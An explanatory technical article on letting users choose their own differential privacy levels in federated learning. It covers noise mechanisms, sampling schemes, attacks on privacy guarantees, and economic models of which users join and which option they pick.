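# Letting users choose their level of differential privacy in federated learning, and how that choice affects who contributes

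## What federated learning and differential privacy offer a participant

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many people or organisations hold separately. Each holder trains a copy of the model on their own data and sends the resulting changes to a coordinating party, which merges the changes from different holders. Google researchers introduced the method in 2016 for mobile phones. According to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), Google has since used it for next-word prediction and emoji suggestion on Android, Apple has built its own system and uses it for Siri, and groups of hospitals and banks train shared models on medical and financial records.

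Differential privacy mathematically guarantees a limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one person's data. It works by adding random noise. More noise gives stronger privacy but a less accurate model, and people differ in how much accuracy they would give up for privacy. Whoever runs the training could therefore let each person pick from several levels of protection or stay out, and those choices would determine whose data shapes the model.

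The server is the party that runs the training and wants the model. A user is anyone who holds data and decides whether to contribute it, such as a phone owner or a hospital. An update is the change to the model that a user sends to the server.

### One round of training

The standard procedure is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) described in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. In each round, the server picks a random fraction of the users and sends them the current model, a long list of numbers called parameters. Each chosen device splits its local data into small batches. For each batch, it computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the model's error on that batch fastest, and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. After one or more passes through its data, the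 device returns the new parameters or, equivalently, the change from the old ones.

The server then averages the updates, weighting each by how much data the user trained on, so a user with 300 of the round's 1,000 examples gets a weight of 0.3. The average becomes the next model, and another round starts. Devices could instead send a single gradient per round, but doing more training on the device cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments.

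None of this hides the data completely. An update cannot contain more information than the data it came from, and usually contains much less, but McMahan and colleagues conceded that users still have to trust the server to some extent. In their example, a model has a separate input for each word in the vocabulary. The gradient is zero for every word the user never typed, so the non-zero entries reveal which words they did.

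Neural networks leak training data in a less obvious way, through the gradients of their first layer. Each unit in that layer multiplies the input by a set of weights and adds a constant, the bias. For a single training example x, the gradient for the weights is c·x and the gradient for the bias is c, so anyone who divides the first by the second recovers x exactly. In a batch, the contributions of many examples add up, and the division works only for a unit that a single example has activated. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) gets around this limit by subtracting each recovered example's contribution from the gradient, which often leaves another unit with only one example, and then repeating the process. A server that trained honestly and only inspected the gradients it received could recover 94 to 100%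 of the images in batches of up to 128 from one round.

That result holds when users send the gradient of one batch and the network's first layer has a particular common form. Federated averaging with several local steps is harder to attack. *Fractional-Order Federated Learning* (2026) lists the conditions that favour such attacks: small batches, a known model, and data with recognisable patterns such as images or text. However, *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that attackers can now work with large batches, accumulate leakage over several rounds and recover text from language models. Participants pose a risk as well as the server, because each receives the merged model and can study it for traces of the others' data.

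### A limit on what one person's data can change

Take a training procedure M that involves some randomness, and run it on two collections of data, d and d′, that are identical except for one user's contribution. Bassily, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels*, state the usual definition: M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results O,

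Pr[M(d) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ O].

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one user's data can change the probability of any result. At ε = 0.5 the data can multiply that probability by at most 1.65, and at ε = 4 by at most 55. At ε = 0 the data could make no difference, so the model would be useless.

Most work on training models uses a looser version that adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side of the inequality. Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, describe δ as the probability that the plain ε guarantee fails. It has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of users, because otherwise a server could satisfy the definition while exposing a few people completely.

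For a single number, the simplest way to meet the definition is the Laplace mechanism, which adds noise from a bell-like distribution with a sharp peak. The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most that one user's data could change the answer. If a user directly reports a value between 0 and 1, the sensitivity is 1 and the noise has variance 2/ε². The variance is 8 at ε = 0.5 and 0.125 at ε = 4, which gives typical errors (standard deviations) of about 2.8 and 0.35. A single report at ε = 0.5 is nearly useless, since the noise is almost three times as wide as the range of possible values. Such reports become usable only when averaged over many people, and an average of 64 reports at ε = 0.5 is as noisy as one report at ε = 4. No later calculation on the noisy value can weaken the guarantee unless it also uses the original data.

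An update can be any size, so a user with unusual data might change the model by more than a fixed amount of noise could hide. Geyer and colleagues therefore clip the updates. They measure the length of each one (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and shrink any that is longer than a bound S to length S. The server adds up the clipped updates, adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation proportional to S, and divides by the number of users in the round. A lower S reduces the noise but discards more of the information in the longest updates. Geyer and colleagues set S to the median update length in each round, and acknowledge that computing this median without noise is, strictly speaking, a small violation of privacy.

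Every round releases another model, so the privacy loss accumulates. Under the plain definition the ε values add, so ten releases at ε = 0.5 amount to ε = 5. Gaussian noise allows tighter accounting, but the total still grows. In Geyer and colleagues' procedure, the server fixes ε in advance, tracks δ, and stops training when δ reaches its limit. An offer of "ε = 0.5" therefore means little unless it covers all of training. The total also depends on how often the same person takes part. For its Android keyboard, Gboard, Google let a device contribute only once in a set period, for example once in 144 hours.

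The same researchers tested how much this reduces accuracy in recognising handwritten digits. Each simulated user held 600 images, mostly of two digits, and ε was 8 throughout.

| Users | Noise | Rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 380 | 97% |
| 100 | ε = 8 | 11 | 78% |
| 1,000 | ε = 8 | 54 | 92% |
| 10,000 | ε = 8 | 412 | 96% |

In one experiment with 100 users, the privacy budget ran out after 11 rounds. With 10,000, it lasted long enough for the model to come within a percentage point of the accuracy reached without noise. Hiding one person takes the same amount of noise whether the sum contains a hundred updates or thousands, so the noise distorts the result less when more people contribute. The task was easy, and the larger groups could only be filled by repeating images, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how a modern model would perform. The effect of group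 size is general, though, so each person who stays out leaves the others with a slightly less accurate model for the same protection.

The scope of the guarantee depends on what counts as one contribution. In much of machine learning, the two collections d and d′ differ by a single record, such as a photograph or a message. A person who has typed ten thousand messages gets little protection from this, because the bound applies to each message separately and weakens as the messages add up. Geyer and colleagues instead let d and d′ differ by all of one user's data, so that the finished model does not reveal whether that user took part. This is the version that matters to someone deciding whether to join, so ε refers to it from here on unless a study uses the weaker one.

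### Whom the user has to trust

The noise can enter at different points, and the choice of point settles who could misuse the data before it arrives.

With central noise, users send their updates as they are, and the server adds noise after merging them. The guarantee protects users against everyone who sees the finished model except the server, which they must trust to add the promised noise and not examine their updates. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google had launched more than thirty Gboard language models this way, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. These figures hold only if the server added the noise as promised, which phone owners could not check.

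With local noise, each user adds noise before anything leaves the device. The user has to trust only the software on that device and, as Aldaghri, Mahdavifar and Beirami (2021) note in *Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Differential Privacy*, has complete control over the level of privacy. However, the result is less accurate than when the server adds the noise. Suppose 10,000 users each hold a value between 0 and 1 and the server computes the average at ε = 0.5. If the server adds noise once, to the average, the typical error from noise is about 0.0003. If every user adds noise separately, it is about 0.03, a hundred times as much.

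Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server see the sum of many updates but none of the individual ones. Users have to trust the cryptography and, in the common versions, an "honest but curious" server, which follows the protocol but may study whatever it receives. The method adds no noise, so the sum can still reveal information about a person, such as whether their data went into it. Designers therefore usually combine it with differential privacy. In one such combination, each user adds a little noise, too little to protect anyone alone, and the server sees only the total, in which the noise has added up. This should give nearly the accuracy of central noise without a trusted server. When Google tried it on a model for selecting text on Android, however, the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee, according to Daly and colleagues, and the company relied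 on empirical tests for leakage instead.

Google has since changed the arrangement more radically. In the system that Daly and colleagues described in September 2026, Gboard devices no longer compute updates. They upload their training data in encrypted form, and only a sealed area of the server's processor, called a trusted execution environment, can decrypt it. That hardware runs only programs that Google has already published in a public log, so outsiders can check for the first time that the central noise is added. The models also became more accurate at smaller privacy budgets. Users now depend on the makers of the hardware, which has known weaknesses, and on somebody reading the log. They can still opt out, but that is the only choice the paper describes, and it gives them much less than the full control over how their data is anonymised that Google's researchers proposed in 2024 for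 a complete system.

### What changes when someone joins

Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, explain the guarantee with a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurer reads the study and raises the smoker's premium. Differential privacy does not count this as a breach, because the study would have reached the same conclusion, and the premium would have risen, even if the smoker had not taken part. It limits the extra risk that comes from a person's own data, but not the harm from what a model reveals about people like them, which they would face even if they stayed out.

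The size of the extra risk depends on ε. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of leading to some particular harm if a user stays out. Leaving δ aside, joining can raise that chance to at most 1.65% at ε = 0.5, and to at most 55% at ε = 4. These are worst-case limits. The real increase may be far smaller, but differential privacy doesn't guarantee that it will be. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) gives ε = 1.234 for the Gboard model for Brazilian Portuguese, 4.84 for English and 11.58 for Mexican Spanish. The limit is a factor of about 3.4 for Brazilian Portuguese and more than 100,000 for Mexican Spanish, so people who use the same keyboard already get very different guarantees depending on their language, without having chosen them.

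A user learns very little from the words "differentially private" alone. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody in a database could be re-identified. It published the *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) to help organisations judge such claims.

Researchers who model the decision to join usually compare the loss of privacy with the benefit by using a privacy sensitivity c, the loss a user feels for each unit of ε. A guarantee of ε therefore means a loss of c times ε for that user. A user joins only if the benefit minus this loss leaves them at least as well off as staying out, a condition called the participation constraint.

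In a small example in the style of Bassily and colleagues, each user holds one value between 0 and 1 and wants to know the population average. A user who stays out has only their own value as an estimate, with a variance of, say, 0.25. Users who join add Laplace noise at ε = 4 and share the average of their reports, which has variance (0.25 + 0.125)/n for n members. If every user has c = 0.02, joining adds a privacy burden of 0.02 × 4 = 0.08, in the same units as the variance. The total burden of joining is then about 0.27 in a pool of two, which is worse than the 0.25 of staying out, and about 0.21 in a pool of three, which is better. A user with c = 0.07 would have a privacy burden of 0.28 and would stay out of a pool of any size.

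A user's best choice depends on more than their own preferences, because the benefit of joining depends on what others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing only their own. If ten users with c = 0.02 all join, each bears a burden of about 0.12 and none wants to leave, so this is an equilibrium. An empty pool is also an equilibrium, because the first user to join would bear the privacy harm and get back only their own value with noise added. At ε = 0.5 the privacy harm falls to 0.01, but the average is so much noisier that joining is not worthwhile until the pool has 35 members, more than these ten users can supply.

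## Defining the privacy options and setting the noise for each

In the pools described above, every member had to accept the same ε, and the user with c = 0.07 would not join at ε = 4. At ε = 1 that user's privacy burden would be 0.07, so joining a large pool would be worthwhile. Admitting this user at ε = 1 while keeping everyone else at ε = 4 requires a definition of differential privacy that allows a different ε for each user, and a way of adding noise that satisfies it.

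### A separate ε for each user

The usual definition needs one change. Each user i has a number εᵢ, and the training procedure M must satisfy

Pr[M(d) ∈ O] ≤ e^(εᵢ) · Pr[M(d′) ∈ O]

for every set of results O and every two collections d and d′ that differ only in user i's data. If Alice chooses ε = 0.5 and Bob chooses ε = 4, the bound on the effect of Alice's data is much tighter than the bound for Bob's. Researchers call this personalised, heterogeneous or individual differential privacy. *Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (2015) proposed it for services such as recommendation systems, on the grounds that a single level for all users and all types of data costs accuracy unnecessarily.

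*Hybrid-PDP* (Ding, Chen and Dong, 2026) notes that the bounds add up across people. Alice's and Bob's data together can therefore change a probability by a factor of up to e^4.5, or about 90. This matters if both phones hold the same conversation, because Alice's strict choice does not protect the copy on Bob's phone.

Ding and colleagues also show that a personal ε can leave individual records underprotected. Under a uniform scheme, a guarantee for all of a user's data protects each record at least as strongly. But suppose a bank customer accepts ε = 4 overall, while the bank's rules require ε = 0.5 for any large cash deposit. The customer's guarantee is too weak for the deposit, and the customer's other bank may have different rules. Their definition enforces both the user's limit and the record's limit, whereas earlier work on federated learning had personalised only one of the two.

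A server that uses a single ε can meet everyone's privacy requirement only if that ε is no larger than the smallest one any user demands. *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets* (Cyffers and Ziani, 2026) gives the example of one person who demands ε = 0.01 in a group where everyone else accepts ε = 1. If the group has 1,000 members and the server wants the average of values between 0 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.14 at ε = 0.01 and 0.0014 at ε = 1, so one person's demand makes the result a hundred times noisier. For the same reason, *Personalized Differential Privacy for Ridge Regression* (2024) found consistently lower errors with personal levels than with a uniform one when some users demanded ε = 0.01.

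Cyffers and Ziani object that this comparison overstates the benefit of personalisation, because it would make more sense for the server to discard that one person's data and run everything else at ε = 1 than to add so much noise. They compared this approach, using the best possible cut-off, with the best-known scheme that weights each person's data according to their ε. With two privacy levels, the weighting scheme reduced the squared error by at most a factor of four, or at most a factor of two if the less demanding group needed no privacy. The advantage can be larger with many levels, and nobody has worked out the corresponding limits for training a model.

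The proof assumes that people who choose strict privacy have the same kind of data as those who choose relaxed privacy, so discarding the strict group only reduces the sample size. If the two groups differ, the cut-off also distorts the average, and the error formula doesn't account for this distortion. Discarding the strict group also defeats the purpose of offering a strict option, since the people it was meant to attract no longer influence the result.

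### What the server can offer

The simplest design offers a single ε, which users accept or decline, as with Gboard's opt-out. This design is easy to explain and keeps all contributors in one group, but users who find that level of privacy too weak can only decline.

Aldaghri and colleagues studied a design that adds noise by default but lets users decline it, as 5% did in the experiments. "Opting out" here means contributing data without protection, the opposite of what it means on Gboard. The design gives the server some updates without noise, but it has no stronger option for people who find the default too weak.

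A menu can offer users several values of ε. *Have it your way* (Boenisch, Mühl et al., 2023) used ε = 1, 2 and 3 for strict, medium and weak protection in its main experiments. *Federated Learning With Individualized Privacy Through Client Sampling* (Lange, Borchardt and Rahm, 2025) used the same values for an easy task and 10, 20 and 30 for harder ones. At ε = 10, a user's data can multiply the probability of a given output by up to about 22,000, so the strict option on one menu may be far weaker than the weak option on another. Boenisch and colleagues want a regulator to ensure that even people who ask for little privacy get enough.

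The options can also differ in what users share, with no ε at all. In Kang, Pedarsani and Ramchandran (2023), *The Fair Value of Data Under Heterogeneous Privacy Constraints in Federated Learning*, a user of an online platform has three choices:

- send nothing;
- let secure aggregation combine their result with those of other users who made the same choice, so that the platform sees only the average;
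- send their own result directly.

According to the paper, these levels are unrelated to differential privacy. In its terms, sending nothing corresponds to ε = 0 and sending everything to an infinite ε. The middle level has no finite ε either, because an exact average contains no noise. Its protection depends on how many others choose it. In one of the paper's examples, five of ten users choose it, and the platform sees the average of their five results. If only one user chose it, the average would be that user's own result. An option with a finite ε and central noise keeps its formal guarantee even if only one person chooses it, although the data may then be useless.

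Kang and colleagues have users pick their own privacy level. In much of the economic literature, users instead report their privacy sensitivity c, and the server chooses an ε for them. Picking a level avoids asking users for a number that Kang and colleagues consider "somewhat nebulously defined", but the server learns less about what would change a user's mind.

### Adding different amounts of noise

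The most direct way to provide several privacy levels is to group users by the option they choose. The server averages each group's clipped updates and adds the noise that the group's ε requires. The noise multiplier is the standard deviation of the noise on the sum of the updates, divided by the clipping bound S. A smaller ε requires a larger multiplier. The standard deviation of the noise on the average is the multiplier times S, divided by the number of users averaged.

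Suppose that S = 1 and the noise multiplier is 1. The noise in each parameter of the average then has a standard deviation of 0.001 for a group of 1,000 users and 0.05 for a group of 20. Clipping limits the length of each user's whole update to 1, but noise is added to every parameter. In a model with a million parameters, the noise would have a total length of about 1 for the large group and 50 for the small one, so it would be much larger than the small group's average update.

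A rarely chosen option therefore yields much noisier data, even before the server raises the multiplier to make that option stricter. If the server pooled all 1,020 users with equal weight, the combined average would have noise of 0.0014, compared with 0.001 without the 20 who chose the rare option. Including those 20 is justified only if the information in their data outweighs the added noise.

Boenisch and colleagues point out another drawback of separate groups. Differential privacy needs less noise when each training step uses a random sample of all the data, and much of that benefit is lost if every step has to draw from one group. Their alternative, Scale, adds noise once to the sum of all the updates in a step and clips strict users' updates to a shorter length. For example, if the noise on the sum has a standard deviation of 2, the noise multiplier (the noise divided by the clipping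 length) is 2 for an update clipped to length 1 and 8 for an update clipped to length 0.25. The small group no longer needs its own noise, but each of its members can have at most a quarter of the influence on the model that a user clipped to length 1 can have.

With local noise, users can choose any ε without the server having to form groups. *A Comprehensive Survey on Local Differential Privacy Toward Data Statistics and Analysis* (2020) defines the guarantee as a requirement that, for any two values v and v′ a user might hold, the probability of sending a particular message differs by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is that user's own choice. The guarantee holds even if nobody else chose the same level, but, as is usual with local noise, the total noise is much greater.

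Users could keep their ε secret, but Chaudhuri and Courtade (2025) warn in *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand* that the server might then collect what is effectively just noise without its operator realising. If users do announce an ε, the server still has to rely on what they report, a problem that *Regulating Clients' Noise Adding in Federated Learning without Verification* (2023) addresses.

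### Drawing strict users less often

The server can also use the same noise and clipping for everyone and vary how often each user takes part. If a user is left out of a round, that round's model update contains nothing from their data. Boenisch and colleagues use an approximation in which a user's total privacy loss is proportional to T·q²/σ², where T is the number of rounds, q is the user's chance of being in a round, and σ is the noise multiplier. They measure the loss in a variant of differential privacy that is easier to add up over rounds, then convert the total to ε. A user who accepts four times as much loss on this measure can take part twice as often.

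The server sets the rates by first choosing an average number of users per round. It starts with the noise that a uniform scheme would need for the strictest group and calculates how often each group could take part before using up its ε. The weaker options allow higher rates, so the rounds would be too large. The server then lowers the noise slightly, which forces every group's rate down, and repeats this until the average round has the intended size. The whole model therefore gets less noise than under the uniform scheme, and strict users take part less often.

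Boenisch and colleagues tested this method, called Sample, on data held in one place, with 34% of the data points at ε = 1, 43% at ε = 2 and 23% at ε = 3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, accuracy was 52.8% when every point had ε = 1, 57.9% with Sample and 58.0% with Scale. But they assigned the levels at random, so the points with stricter privacy were no different from the rest, and the model lost no distinctive information by seeing them less often.

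Lange and colleagues applied Sample to federated learning, where the server draws users instead of single data points and the privacy guarantee covers all of a user's data. They trained image classifiers for 420 rounds, with an average of 30 users per round. They divided the handwritten digits among 3,383 simulated users, the house numbers among 725 and the CIFAR-10 photographs among 500. For the digits and photographs, they compared a random split with a more realistic one, in which each user held one person's handwriting for the digits or an uneven mix of categories for the photographs.

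The shares of users in each group came from two surveys of privacy attitudes published in 2005, before differential privacy existed, so they are a guess at how people would choose between values of ε. The experiment also assumed that everyone took part. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The three levels were ε = 1, 2 and 3 for the digits and 10, 20 and 30 for the other tasks, because models with the lower values did no better than guessing on them.

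| Strict / medium / weak | Digits, random | Digits, by writer | House numbers, random | Photographs, random | Photographs, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 93.9 | 90.7 | 76.5 | 38.4 | 16.8 |
| 54 / 37 / 9 | 95.4 | 93.5 | 78.2 | 41.9 | 25.4 |
| 34 / 43 / 23 | 95.9 | 94.6 | 79.3 | 44.6 | 26.5 |
| 0 / 0 / 100 | 96.5 | 95.1 | 80.9 | 50.1 | 30.1 |
| No noise | 98.2 | 97.0 | 86.6 | 61.0 | 44.2 |

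The first row is the uniform scheme at the strictest level. Compared with it, the 54/37/9 split improved accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points on the randomly spread data and 5.7 on the realistic data. Most of the 5.7-point gain comes from the uneven photographs, where accuracy rose from 16.8% to 25.4%. That is still poor for a ten-category task on which the same network reached 44.2% without noise. Lange and colleagues did not try the alternative that Cyffers and Ziani recommend, dropping the strict users and training on the others at ε = 2 or 20.

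They compared sampling with the noise scaling of Aldaghri and colleagues on handwritten digits split by writer, with 95% of users at ε = 0.6 and 5% without protection. Sampling reached 90.8% accuracy. The 86.9% for noise scaling was taken from Aldaghri and colleagues' paper, so other differences in training may explain part of the gap. In Boenisch and colleagues' tests on central data, the two approaches performed almost equally well.

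Lange and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed every selected user would be available, whereas real phones lose their connection or run out of power. Sampling also has a drawback that may not show up in overall accuracy. If half the users take part twice as often as the rest, that half supplies two thirds of the updates. People who chose strict protection have joined, but the model learns less from them, which matters if their data is unusual.

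### What can weaken the promise

A user's choice of privacy option may itself reveal something about their data. In an example from Chaudhuri and Courtade, people share their body weight, and those with a very high or low weight might demand more privacy. The standard definition of personalised privacy does not protect this choice, because it compares datasets d and d′ that differ only in a user's data, not in their chosen ε. The server could therefore publish everyone's ε without violating any guarantee.

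Keeping the list secret doesn't fully solve the problem. In their more extreme example, everyone with a sensitive trait demands ε = 0 and everyone else demands no privacy. The server weights each person's data by their ε and adds just enough noise to satisfy the strictest contributor. If all users have the trait, the result is pure noise; otherwise it contains no noise. An observer who knows how the trait affects people's choices can therefore conclude from a noisy result that every user has it, even though they all asked for complete protection.

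Cyffers and Ziani prove that the obvious repair, treating the choice as part of the data, would end personalisation. Under this definition, d and d′ may differ in both a person's data and their choice, and the stricter of the two choices sets the bound. Suppose the menu offers ε = 0.5 and ε = 4, and two collections differ only in Bob's data. In a third collection, Bob has chosen 0.5. Moving from the first collection to the third can change a probability by a factor of at most e^0.5, and moving from the third to the second by at most another e^0.5. The first two can therefore differ by a factor of at most e^1, even if Bob chose ε = 4 in both. Everyone gets a guarantee of ε = 1 or better, and the server gains almost nothing from people who would have accepted weaker privacy.

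Chaudhuri and Courtade found a less drastic solution. They compare the result with a user present to the result with that user absent, and use the user's own ε to limit the difference. A person who joins at ε = 0.5 gets that level of protection for their data and their choice of ε together. The two researchers built procedures for averages, frequencies and linear regression that satisfy this definition even when the relationship between users' choices and their data is unknown.

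The points above concern what outsiders can learn. If the server sets the noise, it has to know each user's choice. In federated learning with secure aggregation, this is an extra disclosure, because the server never sees an individual update and the choice may be one of the few things it learns about a user. Boenisch and colleagues see no extra disclosure because the server in their setting already has the data.

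Users also have trouble checking that they got the level they chose. Everyone receives the same model, and it doesn't show a user how tightly the server clipped their update or how often it selected them. Boenisch and colleagues cite evidence that people who can only query a finished model cannot practically work out its privacy guarantees. Cyffers and Ziani list easier auditing as an advantage of a single ε. A public log like Google's could in principle cover several levels, but each user would also need proof that the server had recorded their choice correctly.

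Users who collude with the server can weaken some of the guarantees for other users. *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025) describes this for systems in which an intermediary shuffles users' noisy reports before passing them on. If some users show the server what they sent, the others have fewer reports to hide among, and their ε rises. Collusion also raises ε when users each add a small share of the noise under secure aggregation. If half of them reveal their shares, the server can subtract these, leaving only half of the noise variance to protect the others.

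When privacy levels are set through sampling, a user's privacy depends on other users' choices, even if everyone's ε guarantee holds. *Your Privacy Depends on Others* (Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the fixed size of a round. When many users choose strict protection and are sampled less often, the server has to sample the others more often, and it adjusts the noise so that everyone's guarantee still holds. But each guarantee specifies only one pair of ε and δ. The same procedure also satisfies other pairs, and two procedures that match at one pair can differ widely at others.

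They measured the difference by an attacker's advantage in guessing whether a particular record was in the training data. The advantage is the share of members the attacker correctly identifies minus the share of non-members wrongly identified as members. For people with ε = 8, the theoretical maximum advantage ranged from 0.15 to 0.4, depending on what others had chosen. The risk was higher when a larger share of the others chose stricter protection, so a user who chooses the weak option among mostly strict users is more exposed than ε alone would indicate.

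Users set an upper limit on ε, and the server may go below it. A dishonest server could therefore expose one person by using that person's full ε and giving everyone else much more protection than they asked for. Kaiser and colleagues simulated this attack with 1,000 records from a credit-card data set. When they kept the target at ε = 32 and lowered the others from 32 to 4, 62% of the targets became easier to identify. A group of users could do the same by deliberately choosing strict options. If four of five hospitals conspired against the fifth, they would control 80% of the choices, although they would also get a less accurate model. The researchers tested only the server's version, and they used an unusually small δ of 10⁻¹² to make the effect easier to measure, so it may be weaker at ordinary settings.

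When they delivered the same levels by clipping strict records more tightly, the effect was about ten times smaller, and in theory it should be absent. Sampling, the more accurate method in Lange and colleagues' comparison, is therefore the one that makes users' risks depend on each other. Kaiser and colleagues propose adding a third number to the guarantee to limit how far a user's risk may depart from the risk under a uniform scheme with the same ε and δ. The server could use sampling as long as the risk stayed within that limit, and otherwise switch to tighter clipping or add public data to balance the mix of privacy levels.

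## Predicting who picks each option and who stays out

When Lange and colleagues tested personal privacy levels, they took the size of the group at each level from old surveys and assumed that everyone took part. Someone running a server and planning a real menu of options has to predict how many users will join and which option they will pick. Researchers usually assume that each user weighs the reward for each option against the privacy lost, picks the best one, and stays out if none is worthwhile.

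### A user's decision

Suppose an option comes with a privacy level ε and a reward r. The reward can be money, a better model or anything else that the user gets only by joining. A user with privacy sensitivity c loses cε in privacy. Joining also has a fixed cost k that doesn't depend on the noise, such as the effort of signing up, the computing time, and any distrust of the server that a promise of noise doesn't remove. The user's surplus from the option is

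r − cε − k.

A user who stays out gets zero surplus, so they join only if some option gives them a surplus of at least zero (the participation constraint). If several options do, they pick the one with the largest surplus.

The standard formula for a user's payoff is the payment minus cε, where ε is the privacy loss the user accepts and c is the user's cost per unit of that loss. *JSAM* (2026), a scheme for selecting and paying users in differentially private federated learning, uses this formula. *The Privacy Paradox and Optimal Bias-Variance Trade-offs in Data Acquisition* (2021) adds a cost for the act of reporting data, separate from the loss of privacy.

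Now suppose the menu has a strict option with level ε_S and reward r_S, and a weak option with level ε_W and reward r_W. The fixed cost is the same for both, so it cancels when a user compares them. The user prefers the weak option if

c ≤ (r_W − r_S) / (ε_W − ε_S).

The right-hand side is the extra reward for each extra unit of ε, and can be called the switching cutoff. The strict option is better than staying out if

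c ≤ (r_S − k) / ε_S,

which is the joining cutoff. When the switching cutoff is the lower of the two, users below it take the weak option, users between the cutoffs take the strict option, and the rest stay out. When the switching cutoff is higher, nobody takes the strict option, because everyone who would accept it does even better with the weak one.

For example, suppose the strict option has ε = 1 and a reward of 2, the weak option has ε = 8 and a reward of 5, and k = 0.5. The switching cutoff is then 3/7, or about 0.43, and the joining cutoff is 1.5. Four users would decide as follows.

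| Sensitivity c | Surplus from weak option | Surplus from strict option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 | weak |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | strict |
| 1 | −3.5 | 0.5 | strict |
| 2 | −11.5 | −0.5 | stay out |

If c is spread evenly between 0 and 3 across the population, about 14% of users take the weak option, 36% take the strict one and 50% stay out. Without the strict option, only the 19% of users with c up to 4.5/8, or about 0.56, would join.

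The strict option therefore brings in 31% of the population who would otherwise have stayed out. It also draws away 4.5% who would have accepted ε = 8, such as the user with c = 0.5. They are about a quarter of the people who would have taken the weak option on its own, and the server now gets much noisier data from them.

This balance depends on how sensitive the population is. If c were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, everyone would join even if only the weak option were offered. Adding the strict option would then attract no new users, and 14% of the population would switch to it. The server's operator can't tell which case applies without evidence of how real people choose.

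### How the loss grows with ε

The predictions also assume that a user's loss is proportional to ε. In *Selling Privacy at Auction* (2010), Ghosh and Roth justified this by arguing that the factor e^ε, which limits the change in any event's probability, also limits the change in a person's expected future well-being. For small ε, e^ε is close to 1 + ε, so the person loses at most a fraction of about ε of that well-being. The approximation is good at ε = 0.1, where the two numbers are 1.105 and 1.1, but poor at ε = 8, where they are 2,981 and 9.

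Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, kept the exact factor, e^ε. They let E be the harm a person expects even without joining, which is the sum of each possible harm's size times its probability. Joining can multiply E by at most this factor, so a person who wants full compensation for the worst case needs (e^ε − 1)E.

One of their examples is a smoker who fears that an insurer will find out and charge $1,274 more. The smoker thinks there is a 20% chance of this happening even without joining, perhaps because somebody sees them smoking in the street, so E is about $255. Joining at ε = 1 adds at most $438 to the expected cost. At ε = 8, the formula gives about $760,000, but the smoker can't lose more than $1,274 in total, so the added cost is at most $1,019, about 2.3 times the figure for ε = 1.

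Joining can raise the chance of a rare harm from one in a million to 2.7 in a million at ε = 1, and to about 3,000 in a million (0.3%) at ε = 8. The added risk is about 1,700 times larger with the weak option, ε = 8, whereas the linear formula makes it eight times larger for everybody.

These ratios change the predictions for the two-option menu. Suppose the strict option still costs each user c, but the weak option costs 2.3c instead of 8c. Nobody would take the strict option, and nearly two thirds of the population would take the weak one. If the weak option cost 1,700c, almost nobody would take it. The least sensitive users are always the first to accept weak privacy, but the size of each group depends on what harm people fear and whether they judge it by the worst case.

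Some people may not make this trade at all. *Optimal Data Acquisition with Privacy-Aware Agents* (Cummings, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) models the decision in two ways. In one, users weigh the benefit against cε and compare the result with their best alternative, such as relying on their own data. In the other, each user has a maximum privacy loss and joins whenever the option stays within it. A user with a maximum of ε = 2 would then refuse the weak option however large its benefit, so including them would require a strict option.

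### Why sensitive users may still decline

A strict option reduces only the part of the cost that depends on ε. In the example, raising k from 0.5 to 1 lowers the joining cutoff from 1.5 to 1 but doesn't change the switching cutoff. The weak option keeps its 14% of the population, but the strict option's share falls from 36% to 19%. Above k = 1.57, nobody chooses the strict option. A fixed cost that is the same for everyone drives away the most privacy-sensitive participants first because their net benefit from joining is smallest.

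Fixed costs are probably small for a phone that trains overnight. *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (2026) lists computation, networking, compliance and infrastructure as costs for hospitals, laboratories and companies. It assumes that such an organisation joins only if the shared model is better than the one it could train alone. Adding noise makes the shared model worse without reducing any of these costs.

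Distrust can also raise the ε that users expect. Suppose users believe there is a 10% chance that the server will give them ε = 8 when they choose ε = 1. They then expect an average ε of 1.7, so the joining cutoff falls from 1.5 to 0.88 and the share who join drops from 50% to 29%. The weak option keeps all its users, since they had already accepted ε = 8, and gains a few who no longer think the strict option is worth its lower reward.

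Stronger privacy usually brings a smaller reward, so making the strict option stricter may not help. *INO-SGD* (2026) gives this tradeoff as the reason data owners don't all choose the strongest privacy. Hospitals that will use the trained model themselves want it to be accurate, so they choose the weakest privacy (largest ε) they find acceptable. If the owners won't use the model, the server can pay more for a larger ε.

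Suppose the server halves both the ε and the reward of the strict option, to ε = 0.5 and a reward of 1. Without a fixed cost, the joining cutoff would stay at 2 and the same people would join. With k = 0.5, the cutoff falls from 1.5 to 1, so fewer people join. At ε = 0.25 and a reward of 0.5, the fixed cost equals the reward, and only someone with no privacy concerns would be willing to join.

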